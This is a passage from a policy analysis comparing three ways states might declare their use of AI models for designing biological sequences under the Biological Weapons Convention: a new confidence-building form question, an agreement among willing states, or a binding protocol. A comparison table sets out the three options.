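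The initiative also concerns using AI to check states, whereas in a biodesign declaration a state would tell others about the use of AI in biology. Somebody would still have to persuade states to submit declarations before AI could check them.

### Three routes to a biodesign declaration

Adding a question to the CBM forms is the easiest route. Members have changed the forms before, most recently in 2011, and the text agreed in August 2026 would open a new review. The question could go on the biodefence form and cover whether a programme develops or adapts models to design biological sequences, which teams do so, who pays them, and who makes the designs for them. Nobody appears to have formally proposed this question, so members have not voiced opposition to it. But any state could block it or demand something in return for agreeing, such as the inclusion of Russia's question on military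 laboratories abroad. Many members would also leave it unanswered, given how few file complete reports every year.

Such a form could include the definition and the entry from the nuclear model, but not a duty to answer follow-up questions. The answers would be vague because everyone would receive them.

A group of willing states could go further by making a binding agreement among themselves. They could require detailed entries from their defence laboratories and publicly funded teams, appoint a small secretariat to keep the entries confidential, and invite each other's experts to visit. Argentina and Brazil did something similar in 1991, when they created a joint agency whose inspectors check each country's nuclear material. The chairman's draft encourages voluntary transparency measures and trials of verification methods, which would give such a group some political justification within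 the BWC. The American initiative might provide another starting point if it produced a plan, and Kazakhstan's proposed agency might host the arrangement.

No such group has formed for biodesign. Russia and Iran would probably stay out and might portray the group as an attempt to bypass consensus. The members would then be checking countries they already mostly trusted, but this could still be worthwhile because they would learn which questions researchers could answer, how much the system cost and whether anyone noticed a false entry. The negotiators of a later treaty would need to know all three.

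A binding BWC protocol could have nearly every feature of the nuclear arrangement, including firm duties on states, a confidentiality regime, visits and a council that can find a member in breach. Russia, China, Iran, India and many developing countries have long called for legally binding measures, and European governments have also favoured stronger verification. The United States has the clearest reservations. But support in principle can be misleading. Russia wants a binding agreement but blocked the agenda in December 2025, and states that agree the protocol should be binding disagree about whether it should cover only weapons or also cooperation and trade.

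| | New CBM question | Agreement among willing states | Binding BWC protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to declare | Political | Political or legal, as members choose | Legal, for states that ratify it |
| Who receives the entry | All BWC members | The group, or a secretariat it appoints | A new agency |
| Follow-up questions | Between governments | From members or the secretariat | From the agency, with a duty to answer |
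| Visits | None | By invitation or prior agreement | On terms set by the treaty |
| Who can find a breach | Nobody | The other members | A council |
| Likely absentees | States that already send no reports | Russia and Iran | The United States, on its present position, and any state that does not ratify |
| Earliest likely start | After the 2027 conference | Whenever a group agrees | After 2032, unless members call a special conference |

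States could pursue more than one route. If members added a simple question to the biodefence form after 2027, the proposed verification group could see which answers were useful and make them part of a mandatory declaration, as the draft's language on harmonisation allows. But states might resist even a modest question if they suspected that a voluntary answer would later become a legal duty.
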